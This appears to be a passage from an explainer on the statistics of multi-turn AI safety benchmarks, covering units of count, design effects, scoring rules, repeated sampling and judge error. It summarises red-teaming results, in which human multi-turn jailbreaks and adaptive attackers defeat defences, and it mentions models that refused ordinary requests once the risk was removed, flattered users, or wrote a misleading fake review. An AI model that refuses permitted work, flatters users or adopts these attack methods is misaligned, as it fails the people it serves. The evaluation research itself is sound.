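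| Model | Risk present (%) | Risk removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7 | 71.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2 | 84.4 |

The final message was the same in both columns, so the changed fact accounts for the difference. This is strong evidence that the danger in these items lies in the earlier turns, and that capable models can take those turns into account. The models were also somewhat overcautious, holding back in 15 to 29 per cent of the cases in the right-hand column, where the risk had been removed.

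Deng and colleagues tested whether DailySafe items become easier as single requests by combining each conversation's messages and images in their original order. The average share of safe results hardly changed, falling from 57.4 to 56.2 per cent. It rose for seven models, by up to 6.5 points, and fell for nine, by up to 10.8. In TurnFlow, by contrast, models consistently passed a substantial share of the scenarios they had consistently failed in conversation when Chen and colleagues put everything into one prompt. They suggest that a model in conversation becomes committed to its earlier replies. This may matter less in DailySafe, where nobody pushes the model towards a bad plan and the hard part is connecting two facts.

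Part of the difficulty in DailySafe comes from the photographs rather than the conversation. When Deng and colleagues replaced each one with a written description, 14 of the 16 models did better, and one improved by 30.6 points.

### Length, adaptation and the MHJ result

Longer conversations usually produce more failures, but they rarely differ from shorter ones in length alone. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) attributes the drop in safety in its multi-turn results to a combination of two causes: the model has to stay consistent over more turns, and the attacks adapt to its replies, so later messages are better disguised. Results from DiagSafe's escalating conversations are hard to interpret for much the same reason. To separate the two effects, a tester could add harmless turns without changing the final request, or adapt the messages while keeping the number of turns constant.

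MHJ is the best-known demonstration of what human testers can do by adapting. Li and colleagues tested four defences, all built on a small version of Meta's Llama 3. They compared their testers with six automated attacks that each used a single request. In the last column below, a goal counts as reached if any of the six attacks reached it.

| Defence | People in conversation (%) | Best automated attack (%) | Six automated attacks combined (%) |
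|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 35.0 | 68.3 |
| CYGNET | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

People succeeded more often than automated attacks against every defence, but the headline gap, over 70 per cent compared with single digits, describes only LAT and CYGNET. People scored below 70 per cent against RR, and automated attacks scored well above single digits against DERTA. The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human result.

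The table can't show why, because both the attacker and the number of turns changed. Separating the two effects would also require tests with people limited to one message and software allowed several, which Li and colleagues propose as future work. They report that 91.6 per cent of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but nobody had told the testers to be brief, so some of those attacks might have worked in one message.

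The testers and the automated attacks also worked under different conditions. The testers could send as many messages as they liked within their 30 minutes and could change the setting that controls how random the replies are. Two of the automated attacks had access to the model's internal workings, which the testers lacked. The checks on success were, if anything, stricter for people. Li and colleagues say the results are not a one-to-one comparison. But MHJ shows that, at least for these defences in 2024, a low success rate for those automated attacks did not guarantee that a determined person with a chat window would fail. It is still unclear how much of the gap came from the conversation itself.

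### Items that have already beaten a model

Benchmark developers often keep only the items that some model has failed. This saves effort, since a test that every model passes reveals little, but it also changes what the failure rate means. The MHJ dataset contains only successful attacks. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from difficult real conversations "in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses", and warns in its GPT-5.5 safety report that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. To test Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic picked real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user or given in too easily.

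The selection method can also favour conversations with the harm in a particular place. For its *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. In each category, it kept the 200 whose last user message scored highest on its automatic moderation system. This selects conversations that end with an openly harmful message, and would tend to miss the shopkeeper's, which ends with only a request to rework a paragraph.

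Building a benchmark from items a model has failed can greatly raise that model's failure rate, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an old model has a 0.8 chance of failing each of 100 items and a 0.05 chance of failing each of another 900. In one run it should fail about 80 of the first group and 45 of the second, or 125 of the 1,000, a rate of 12.5 per cent. The testers keep those 125 items as their new benchmark and run the old model again. It should now fail 0.8 × 80 + 0.05 × 45 ≈ 66 of them, or 53 per cent, which is more than four times the original rate even though the model hasn't changed.

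If a new model also fails 12.5 per cent of the original 1,000 items, but its weaknesses are unrelated to the old model's, it should fail about 12.5 per cent of the selected items too. It would then look four times as safe as the old model on the new benchmark, although both are equally likely to fail an item from the original pool. Real models from one developer probably share many weaknesses, which would shrink the gap. But a fall in the failure rate on such a benchmark still overstates the improvement. To measure it fairly, testers would also need to run both models on items chosen without looking at either model's results.

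## How many test items does a set of conversations contain?

The size of a conversation benchmark can mean its number of harmful goals, conversations, user messages, scored replies or runs (one item tried once on one model). Most of these numbers are usually the same for single requests, but they differ for conversations, and each can be correct.

For example, Li and colleagues' dataset of human attacks, MHJ, contains 537 conversations made up of 2,912 prompts. It is the same size as a benchmark of 537 single requests if we count conversations, but more than five times as large if we count prompts.

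In Cisco's paired tests, the count also depends on the number of models tested. The company's total of 30,090 single-turn prompts is 2,006 prompts for each of 15 models. Testing a sixteenth model on the same prompts would add 2,006 to the total.

| | Single-turn prompts | Conversations | Attacks within the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 models | 30,090 | 1,456 | 6,986 |
| Average per model | 2,006 | about 97 | about 466 |

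Cisco uses attacks as the denominator for its multi-turn rates. Its totals work out to about 4.8 attacks per conversation, although it describes an attack as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, which sounds like a whole conversation. The calculations below treat an attack as one turn. If an attack is instead one of several attempts grouped under a conversation, the same arithmetic applies to attempts.

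Which number a reader needs depends on the question. The number of replies affects how much a test costs to run, while the number of goals is a better measure of its breadth. The precision of the final percentage depends on the number of independent observations, which may be far smaller than the number of replies.

### Three rates from one set of results

Suppose a benchmark has 400 single requests and 100 conversations of five turns each, and a model gives these results:

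| | Single requests | Conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Items with at least one unsafe reply | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Replies | 400 | 500 | 900 |
| Unsafe replies | 20 | 45 | 65 |

A tester could report any of these unsafe rates:

- by item: 50 ÷ 500 = 10 per cent
- by reply: 65 ÷ 900 ≈ 7.2 per cent
- as the mean of the two forms' item rates: (5 + 30) ÷ 2 = 17.5 per cent

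The rates differ because each method weights the conversations differently. Counting by item gives a conversation the same weight as a single request, so the conversations have a fifth of the total weight. Counting by reply gives them more than half. This lowers the rate, even though the model did worse in conversation, because most replies in the conversations were safe, including in conversations that failed. The model failed 30 per cent of the conversations but gave an unsafe reply in only 9 per cent of the turns. Averaging the rates for the two forms gives each form half the weight, however many items it has.

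The tester could also count by goal. If each conversation has the same goal as one of the single requests, the benchmark has 400 goals. The model failed on between 30 and 50 of them in at least one form, depending on how much the two sets of failures overlap. The failure rate by goal is therefore between 7.5 and 12.5 per cent.

These rates measure different things, and none is the true unsafe rate. The rate by reply estimates how often a reply is unsafe, and the rate by item estimates how often an item ends in failure, for this mix of items. The mean of the two forms is harder to interpret because it describes a benchmark in which half the items are conversations, and the actual benchmark had a different mix. Its advantage is that it stays the same when testers add more items of one form, provided the new items are as hard as the old ones.

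### How the mix moves the score

When testers pool the two forms by item, the score depends on the share of conversations, w:

pooled rate = (1 − w) × rate on single requests + w × rate on conversations

The table applies this to the model above, which always fails 5 per cent of single requests and 30 per cent of conversations. The last column assumes that 9 per cent of the replies in its conversations are always unsafe.

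| Single requests | Conversations | Unsafe rate by item (%) | Unsafe rate by reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 50 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| 400 | 100 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| 350 | 150 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| 250 | 250 | 17.5 | 8.3 |

The rate by item more than doubles from the first row to the last, though the model doesn't change. DiagSafe's ratio of 7 to 3 corresponds to the third row.

A new edition of a benchmark can therefore make an improved model look worse. Suppose the developer reduces the model's failures to 4 per cent of single requests and 24 per cent of conversations, while the benchmark's makers change its contents from 400 single requests and 100 conversations to 250 of each. The model has improved on both forms, but its pooled failure rate rises from 10 to 14 per cent. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

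The mix can also decide which of two models looks safer. A second model might fail 9 per cent of single requests and 14 per cent of conversations. With 400 single requests and 100 conversations, both models would fail 10 per cent overall. With fewer conversations the original model would look safer, and with more the second one would.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem in *GYROval*, with a benchmark of cultural values. Changes in topic, role, language or randomness could shift a model's score by more than 20 per cent of the scale, although the models' ranking stayed largely the same. They recommend reporting a score together with the mix of items that produced it. For a safety benchmark with both single requests and conversations, the simplest way to do that is to publish a separate rate for each, as Cisco does.

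Even with separate rates, some choices about weighting remain. When Cisco combines models to give a rate for, say, one style of attack, it divides all successes by all attempts, so a model with more attempts influences the result more than it would in a plain average over models.

### Per user or per message

The same arithmetic applies to chatbot users and their messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT's weekly active users and the share of messages that show signs of serious distress. These figures describe what users write, so they don't measure how often the model responds unsafely.

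| Signs of | Share of weekly users (%) | Share of messages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania is about seven times the share of messages showing them, and for emotional attachment it is about five times. Both ratios are rough, because rounding alone means the first could be anywhere from about 4 to 15. The share of users is larger because one message with such signs can be enough to count a person, while all of that person's other messages still count toward the message total. If people with signs of psychosis or mania wrote as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages would have shown such signs. If they wrote twice as many, about one in 14 would have.

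The figures in the last row can't be compared in the same way, because OpenAI defines the behaviour differently in the two columns. The user figure covers conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The message figure also includes implicit indicators, and thoughts of suicide without a plan. Applying the broader definition to users could only raise their share, so the ratio under a single definition would be at least three.

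Counting by user also makes a detector's mistakes matter more. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when events are so rare. If a detector wrongly flags one ordinary message in 100,000, it adds only 0.001 percentage points to the share of messages. But someone who sends 50 messages a week has 50 chances of a false flag, so if one flag is enough to count a user, about 0.05 per cent of such users would be counted by mistake. That is most of the 0.07 per cent in the first row, though OpenAI may well require more than one flagged message. A safety judge has the same repeated chances to make a mistake when one unsafe reply is enough to fail a conversation.

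The unit can be unclear even within a single announcement. OpenAI says that experts compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on challenging conversations, and gives sample sizes of 677, 630 and 507 for the three topics. These are probably numbers of responses, though they could be read as numbers of conversations, because they add up to 1,814 and OpenAI says elsewhere that the experts reviewed "more than 1,800 model responses". If both models answered each conversation, there were at most about half as many conversations as responses.

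### Why five turns are not five tests

Two observations are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help you predict the result of the other. Turns in the same conversation are rarely independent. They usually share a harmful goal and a user, and the model reads its own earlier replies, which might include part of a misleading review or a refusal, before it writes the next one. Knowing that the third reply was unsafe would therefore change most people's guess about the fourth.

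Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of turns per conversation and r is the correlation between the results of turns in the same conversation. The effective sample size is the number of replies divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent observations that would carry the same amount of information. Each reply counts as a full observation if r is 0, because the turns are then independent. If r is 1, all the turns in a conversation have the same result, so five replies give no more information than one.

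Cisco's result for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much this can matter. The model had a multi-turn ASR of 11.16 per cent, which would fit 52 successes in 466 attacks. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true rate in 95 of 100 repetitions of the test, extends this far on either side:

half-width = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.1116 and n = 466, the half-width is 2.9 percentage points. This formula, which Cisco uses, treats all 466 attacks as independent. With 4.8 attacks per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3.8 × 0.5 = 2.9, and the effective sample size is about 161. The half-width then grows to 4.9 points. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, so the table includes other values.

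| Assumed correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval around 11.16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 466 | ± 2.9 points |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 338 | ± 3.4 points |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 161 | ± 4.9 points |
| 1 | 4.8 | 97 | ± 6.3 points |

Cisco warns that its half-widths may understate the uncertainty because the formula is a poor approximation for small groups of attacks. This problem is separate from correlation.

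There is a case for using the last row for live attacks. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that when an attacker adapts each message to the previous reply, the whole campaign is one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages. A second trial would require starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over. By that standard, Cisco ran at most about 97 trials per model, and the relevant rate would be the share of campaigns that succeeded, which could be far from 11 per cent.

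Single requests aren't always independent either. Benchmark makers often write many requests from a few templates, and DiagSafe's generator wrote its items in batches of ten, each for one kind of harm. Kaur calculates that in groups of 25 related prompts, a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29 per cent of the nominal one. A long list of near-identical requests can therefore lose more information to correlation than a set of conversations.

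### Measuring the correlation instead of assuming it

A tester who has the individual results doesn't need to guess r. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the tester drew a new set of items, and the 95 per cent half-width is 1.96 times as large. Miller, who works at Anthropic, adds a correction to the ordinary formula:

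SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

In a safety test, sᵢ is 1 if reply i is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, s̄ is the average over all n replies, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different replies from the same conversation. Two replies that are both unsafe or both safe add to the uncertainty, because their differences from s̄ have the same sign and their product is therefore positive. A pair with one safe and one unsafe reply reduces the uncertainty.

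There is a quicker way to get almost the same number by hand. For each conversation, take the number of unsafe replies and subtract the average number per conversation. Then square the differences, add them up, take the square root and divide by n. In the invented benchmark, the 100 conversations contain 45 unsafe replies, an average of 0.45. Suppose that 15 of the 30 failed conversations have one unsafe reply and the other 15 have two. The sum is

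70 × (0 − 0.45)² + 15 × (1 − 0.45)² + 15 × (2 − 0.45)² = 54.75

and the clustered standard error is √54.75 ÷ 500, or about 1.5 percentage points. The ordinary formula gives 1.3 points. The difference is small here because the unsafe replies are spread over many conversations. The next table shows what happens if the same 45 unsafe replies are distributed differently.

| How the 45 unsafe replies are distributed | Unsafe rate by reply (%) | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) |
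|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 45 conversations | 9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| One in each of 15 conversations, two in each of another 15 | 9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Five in each of 9 conversations | 9 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

In the last row every conversation is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the standard error is what 100 independent replies would give. In the first row the correction lowers the standard error, because one unsafe reply in a conversation rules out another. Something like this could happen in a live test that stops at the first success. Correlation between turns usually makes a result less certain, but a tester has to check the data to know whether it does.

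Miller compares clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks of reading and mathematics. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9, so the questions carried roughly as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same mathematical questions in many languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The correction can therefore be anything from negligible to very large, and a reader can't guess it from a description of the benchmark. These results don't show what r would be in a safety conversation, because they come from separate questions and not turns. Miller suggests publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which for a conversation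 benchmark means the number of conversations next to the number of replies.

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are too few clusters, and Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50. Cisco's 97 conversations per model would meet this minimum, but most of its breakdowns by type of content would not.

### Repeated runs and the Claude 2 figures

Testers often send a model the same item several times because its answers vary. This repetition makes the estimate for that item more precise but doesn't add a new item. Miller recommends averaging the scores of the repeated answers to each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

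Repeating questions helps more when more of the uncertainty comes from the model's randomness rather than from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. No amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two-thirds, so a larger reduction requires more questions.

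Kaur found mixed units in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. According to Kaur, the card reports that on 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. That is 1.2 per cent of the prompts, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. The four cases are prompts, but the judge scored 1,640 responses, because Anthropic had sampled five for each prompt.

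Users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the number could be from 4 to 20, or 0.24 to 1.2 per cent of responses. Kaur adds that, according to the card, the model went wrong in about half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt. Results for the same prompt were therefore correlated but not always identical, and nobody can calculate the correlation from what Anthropic published. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would give an impressively low rate, but it would divide a count of prompts by a count of responses.

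The same mistake is easy to make with conversations. In the invented benchmark, dividing the 30 failed conversations by the 500 replies gives 6 per cent, which is neither the share of conversations that failed nor the share of replies that were unsafe.

### Small sets and clean results

Conversations are expensive, so conversation benchmarks tend to be small, and the usual formulas work badly on small samples. The half-width formula is justified for large samples by the central limit theorem (CLT). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the usual formulas on simulated data, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates and generated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. With 100 observations, the usual 95 per cent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, and did worse on smaller sets.

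The formula fails most obviously when a model has no failures. p is then 0, so the half-width is also 0 and the result appears certain. This can easily happen in a safety test of a good model. Cisco's breakdown by model and type of content typically has five attacks per cell. If none of the five succeeds, the usual interval runs from 0 to 0 per cent. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0 to 43 per cent, and it still assumes that the five attacks are independent.

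Clustered standard errors don't solve the problem. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small sets of related questions, intervals made with Miller's method also missed the true rate too often. The only method they tried that stayed reliable at every size was a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters. They accept the usual formulas for benchmarks of thousands of independent questions, so they disagree with Miller mostly about the small sets typical of conversation tests.

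What a result with no failures does establish is an upper limit on the failure rate. For n independent trials, the 95 per cent limit is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3 ÷ n. Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model with no failures on it probably has a failure rate below 0.57 per cent on requests of that kind. Now suppose a model gives no unsafe reply in the 100 five-turn conversations. Treating the 500 replies as independent gives a limit of 0.6 per cent. Treating the 100 conversations as the trials gives about 3 per cent, as a limit on the share of conversations that fail. A developer could truthfully report "no failures in 500 replies", but a reader who wants to know how often a conversation goes wrong should use the second figure.

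Whether a limit of that size is reassuring depends on how rare the harm is. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through 520 independent prompts without a failure. For a model that fails 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance is 59 per cent, so it will more likely than not produce a clean result. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 prompts. If each trial is a five-turn conversation, the model must produce about 15,000 replies.

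Kaur doesn't conclude that a few conversations provide less evidence than many requests. A test is informative if a dangerous model is much more likely to fail it than a safe one. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones, one failed campaign makes the odds that a model is safe nine times as high. A tester would need about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure to get the same evidence, if a dangerous model fails on 0.1 per cent of prompts and a safe one on 0.05 per cent. But if the campaign succeeds against 85 per cent of safe models instead of 10, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than the single one did.

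These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to find. To estimate the first, a tester has to run the campaign on a model already known to have the weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often attacks on them succeed. Without that figure, if 20 long conversations produce no failure, a reader can't tell whether the model resisted a serious attempt or the attackers were unlikely to succeed against any model.

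## How does the scoring rule change the number of failures counted?

A judge can label every reply in a conversation, but counting failed conversations also requires a rule for combining those labels into one result. Benchmarks use different rules, so the same transcript can pass under one and fail under another. Under some rules, a model also has more chances to fail as a conversation gets longer, while it has only one chance to fail on a single request.

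### One transcript under five rules

For example, the shopkeeper's conversation could continue for a fifth turn. After the model writes the misleading review at the fourth turn, she asks for ten more under other names, and the model refuses, explaining that invented reviews mislead buyers. A judge scores each reply from 1 (very unsafe) to 10 (completely safe), and the tester treats any score below 7 as unsafe.

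| Turn | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists what shoppers look for in a kettle review | 10 |
| 2 | Describes the new kettle | 10 |
| 3 | Writes a paragraph in the voice of a busy parent | 8 |
| 4 | Turns it into a five-star review by an owner of six months | 3 |
| 5 | Refuses to write ten more reviews | 9 |

Five common rules give these results:

| Rule | What the tester does | Result |
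|---|---|---|
| Any-turn | Fails the conversation if at least one reply is unsafe | Fail |
| Final-turn | Scores only the last reply | 9, pass |
| Lowest score | Takes the lowest score of any turn | 3, fail |
| Average | Takes the mean score over all turns | 8, pass |
| Whole transcript | Has the judge read everything and give one verdict | Probably fail, since the shopkeeper has her review |

With the same threshold, the any-turn and lowest-score rules fail the same conversations. The lowest score also shows how bad the worst reply was.

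Averaging hides isolated failures. If one reply scores 3 and all the others score 10, the average is below 7 only in a two-turn conversation. With three turns it is 7.7, and each additional harmless turn raises it.

The final-turn rule makes the result depend on where the conversation stops. The kettle conversation would have counted as a failure if the shopkeeper had left after the fourth turn. The rule works best when the last message asks for the harmful result, because the tester then needs only one label per conversation.

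Judging the whole transcript can catch harm that no single reply contains. A model might refuse to write a false review of a kettle but then supply, in three separate replies, a customer's name, a catchy title and an account of six months with the kettle. Each reply looks harmless alone, but together they make up the review. However, the judge may overlook a brief lapse in a long, otherwise careful conversation.

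### The lowest score in SafeDialBench

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) applies the lowest-score rule to 4,053 conversations of 3 to 10 turns in Chinese and English. Human annotators used seven general styles of manipulation to write the user messages while talking to one of three chat models. Each tested model receives these conversations as its history, so the earlier replies come from the dataset. A judge model scores every new reply from 1 to 10 on three abilities: recognising a risk, handling it, and keeping a consistent position. The conversation's score is the lowest score of any turn, and a score below 7 counts as a successful attack.

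Cao and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the turns of a conversation are connected, so "a single compromised response can undermine the entire dialogue". This is persuasive when a reply contains something dangerous, since a later refusal doesn't take it back. The point about connected turns is weaker in SafeDialBench itself, because the fixed history replaces a model's bad reply before the next turn.

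The main objection to the rule is that it penalises long conversations. If every reply independently had a 10 per cent chance of scoring below 7, a three-turn conversation would fail 27 per cent of the time and a ten-turn conversation 65 per cent, although the model was no worse at turn ten than at turn one. This is reasonable if the score is meant to show how often conversations go wrong, because longer ones contain more replies that could fail. But the score is misleading as a measure of how likely the model is to fail at each turn, and two benchmarks with conversations of different lengths will give different rates for the same model.

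Cao and colleagues also report scores for each turn, which avoid this problem. Under one style of manipulation, scores moved up and down during the first three turns and fell markedly after the fourth. The models therefore did worse later in the conversations, in addition to having more chances to fail. But as in DiagSafe, the later messages may have been harder.

The attack success rates also depend on the threshold of 7. The average scores of 18 models on recognising aggressive content ranged only from 6.64 to 6.96. With averages so close to the threshold, moving it by a point would probably have changed the rates a great deal. The highest rate was 69.6 per cent, for the small model Baichuan2-7B-Chat. The judge, an older OpenAI model called GPT-3.5 Turbo, agreed with human experts more than 80 per cent of the time on a sample of 100 conversations, so many of its scores could still be wrong.

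### More turns, more chances

The effect of length is easy to calculate if the replies in a conversation are independent. Let p be the chance that a reply is unsafe. The chance that it is safe is 1 − p, and the chance that all T replies in a conversation are safe is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times. Under the any-turn rule, the conversation therefore fails with chance

1 − (1 − p)^T

If p is 3 per cent, a five-turn conversation fails 14.1 per cent of the time and a ten-turn conversation 26.3 per cent.

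Correlation between turns can change this result. Suppose 3 per cent of conversations have an unsafe reply at every turn and the rest have none. The share of unsafe replies is still 3 per cent, but only 3 per cent of conversations fail, however long they are. The table shows four ways that 3 per cent of the replies in five-turn conversations could be unsafe.

| How the unsafe replies fall | Conversations that fail (%) |
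|---|---|
| 3% of conversations fail at every turn, the rest never | 3.0 |
| 5% of conversations have a 60% chance of failing at each turn, the rest none | 4.9 |
| Every reply fails independently | 14.1 |
| No conversation has more than one unsafe reply | 15.0 |

A failure rate of 3 per cent on single requests and 14 per cent on five-turn conversations is therefore weak evidence that conversation makes a model more likely to fail on any given turn, because five independent chances to fail at 3 per cent each would also give 14 per cent. A rate of 30 per cent on the conversations would be much stronger evidence, because extra chances alone can't raise the rate above T × p, which is 15 per cent here.

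Only some turns give the model a real chance to fail. In the longer kettle conversation, only the last two messages ask for a false review. If the model has a 3 per cent chance of writing one each time and no chance of an unsafe reply earlier, the formula gives 5.9 per cent instead of 14.1. A tester who puts the full number of turns into the formula may therefore overestimate the effect of repeated chances.

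### The same request, many times

A single request also has repeated chances to produce a harmful reply if the tester sends it more than once. Chouldechova and colleagues call a rate "one-shot" if it comes from one reply per request, and "Top-1" if it counts a request as a success when at least one of K replies is harmful. If each reply to a request has chance p of being harmful, the Top-1 chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is the formula for conversations with K in place of T.

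Comparing results scored under different rules can be misleading. One published study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own attack and 31 per cent for an older one on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023. The study collected 392 replies to each request for its own attack and judged the one that looked most harmful, but it judged only a single reply for the older attack. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of getting a harmful reply on each try, it has a 98 per cent chance of getting at least one in 392 tries.

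To measure the effect, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They collected 49 replies to each request under each of 49 settings that affect how random the replies are. The one-shot rate stayed near 20 per cent except at the most random settings, but the Top-1 rate rose as the replies became more random.

Very different situations can produce the same 20 per cent rate on one try, which explains the result. If 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate is 20 per cent with either one try or 49. If every request has a 20 per cent chance on each try, the rate with one try is still 20 per cent, but with 49 tries nearly every request succeeds at least once. More randomness moved the models part of the way towards the second situation. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but more had at least a small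 chance.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, collecting 50 replies to each at a very random setting. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83 per cent of the requests. That other study had reported 31 per cent with one reply per request, and 88 per cent for the most successful of its 17 attack methods, which had about 50 tries. Repeating the unaltered request therefore worked nearly as well as the best attack.

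This comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many of the 160 requests are harmless to answer, such as one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Llama 2 is also an old model, and a newer one that refuses the same requests every time would have few additional failures over 50 tries.

A tester should therefore give single requests the same number of attempts as a conversation before concluding that the conversational form causes a higher failure rate. That number isn't always obvious. The five-turn kettle conversation might count as five attempts or only two, depending on whether the harmless early turns are included. Publishing the single-request failure rate after one, two and five attempts would let readers choose which to compare with the conversation's rate.

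### Fifteen attempts without memory

If the tested model starts afresh for each attempt, any rise in the attack success rate must come from the attempts themselves, not from a shared conversation. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested models this way on 21 invented tasks. In each task, the tested model has a job, such as recommending whether a conference should accept a paper, and an attacking model controls part of the text it works with. The attacker reads the replies and can make up to 15 attempts, called rounds, but the tested model keeps no memory of earlier rounds. The run ends at the first success, which software detects with fixed checks, such as whether the model recommended acceptance.

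Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, which gave 315 runs per tested model.

| Tested model | Success in round 1 (%) | Success within 15 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 16.8 |

Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3 to 19.0 per cent, in an earlier abstract for the ICML 2026 conference.

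A benchmark that scored only the first attempt would have recorded almost no failures for these models. The table doesn't show whether the later failures occurred because the attacks improved or because the attackers had more tries. If each of fifteen independent rounds had a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 14 per cent, close to Gemini's figure. The other two models had no failures in 315 first rounds, but that is still compatible with a failure chance of almost 1 per cent per round.

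Jain and colleagues ran a control on three of the tasks to test whether attackers succeeded by learning from earlier attempts or by having more tries. Attackers that could read their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs. Attackers without that information also had 15 attempts but succeeded in none of 36 runs. Learning from earlier attempts therefore mattered more than the number of tries, at least on these tasks. The sample is small, and two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the attacker had already repaired the faulty code when the model approved it.

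In another control, on runs with Opus as the attacker, the tested models had access to the earlier rounds. The attacker's success rate fell from 57.4 per cent of 54 runs to 31.5 per cent, and to 14.8 per cent when Jain and colleagues also gave the attacker instructions suited to a continuing dialogue. One explanation is that a model with access to earlier attempts can recognise a new one as a variation. Conversation history can therefore make a model safer, though this experiment covers only three tasks.

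Some of the successes also depended on chance. Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attempts, using a fresh session for each message. The sequences succeeded again in 67.2 per cent of trials on the same model and succeeded in 11.8 per cent on other models. The replays used a cautious test of success, which may account for some of the difference from the original results.

### Judge errors over several turns

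Even when both forms have the same number of attempts, the judge can create a difference between them. Let a be the true unsafe rate. A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe replies that it labels unsafe, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe replies that it wrongly labels unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result:

expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

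If 1 per cent of replies are unsafe, and a judge flags 90 per cent of unsafe replies and 2 per cent of safe ones, the measured failure rate is 0.90 + 1.98 ≈ 2.9 per cent. More than two-thirds of the reported failures would be false alarms.

A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each model's replies are harmful and the judge is right about 80 per cent of each model's replies, but the measured rates of harmful replies are 46 and 60 per cent. This would happen if the judge flagged 76 per cent of the first model's harmful replies and 16 per cent of its safe ones, but 90 and 30 per cent of the second model's. They also mention a real case in which judges often mistook a safe habit of an older model, Claude 2.1, for harmful behaviour.

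Under the any-turn rule, false alarms add up. With an FPR of 2 per cent and independent errors, a judge wrongly fails a conversation of five safe replies with chance

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6 per cent

A perfectly safe model would then have a measured unsafe rate of 2 per cent on single requests and 9.6 per cent on conversations. The difference would be smaller if the errors were concentrated in the same conversations, for example because the judge repeatedly misclassified one polite form of refusal as unsafe.

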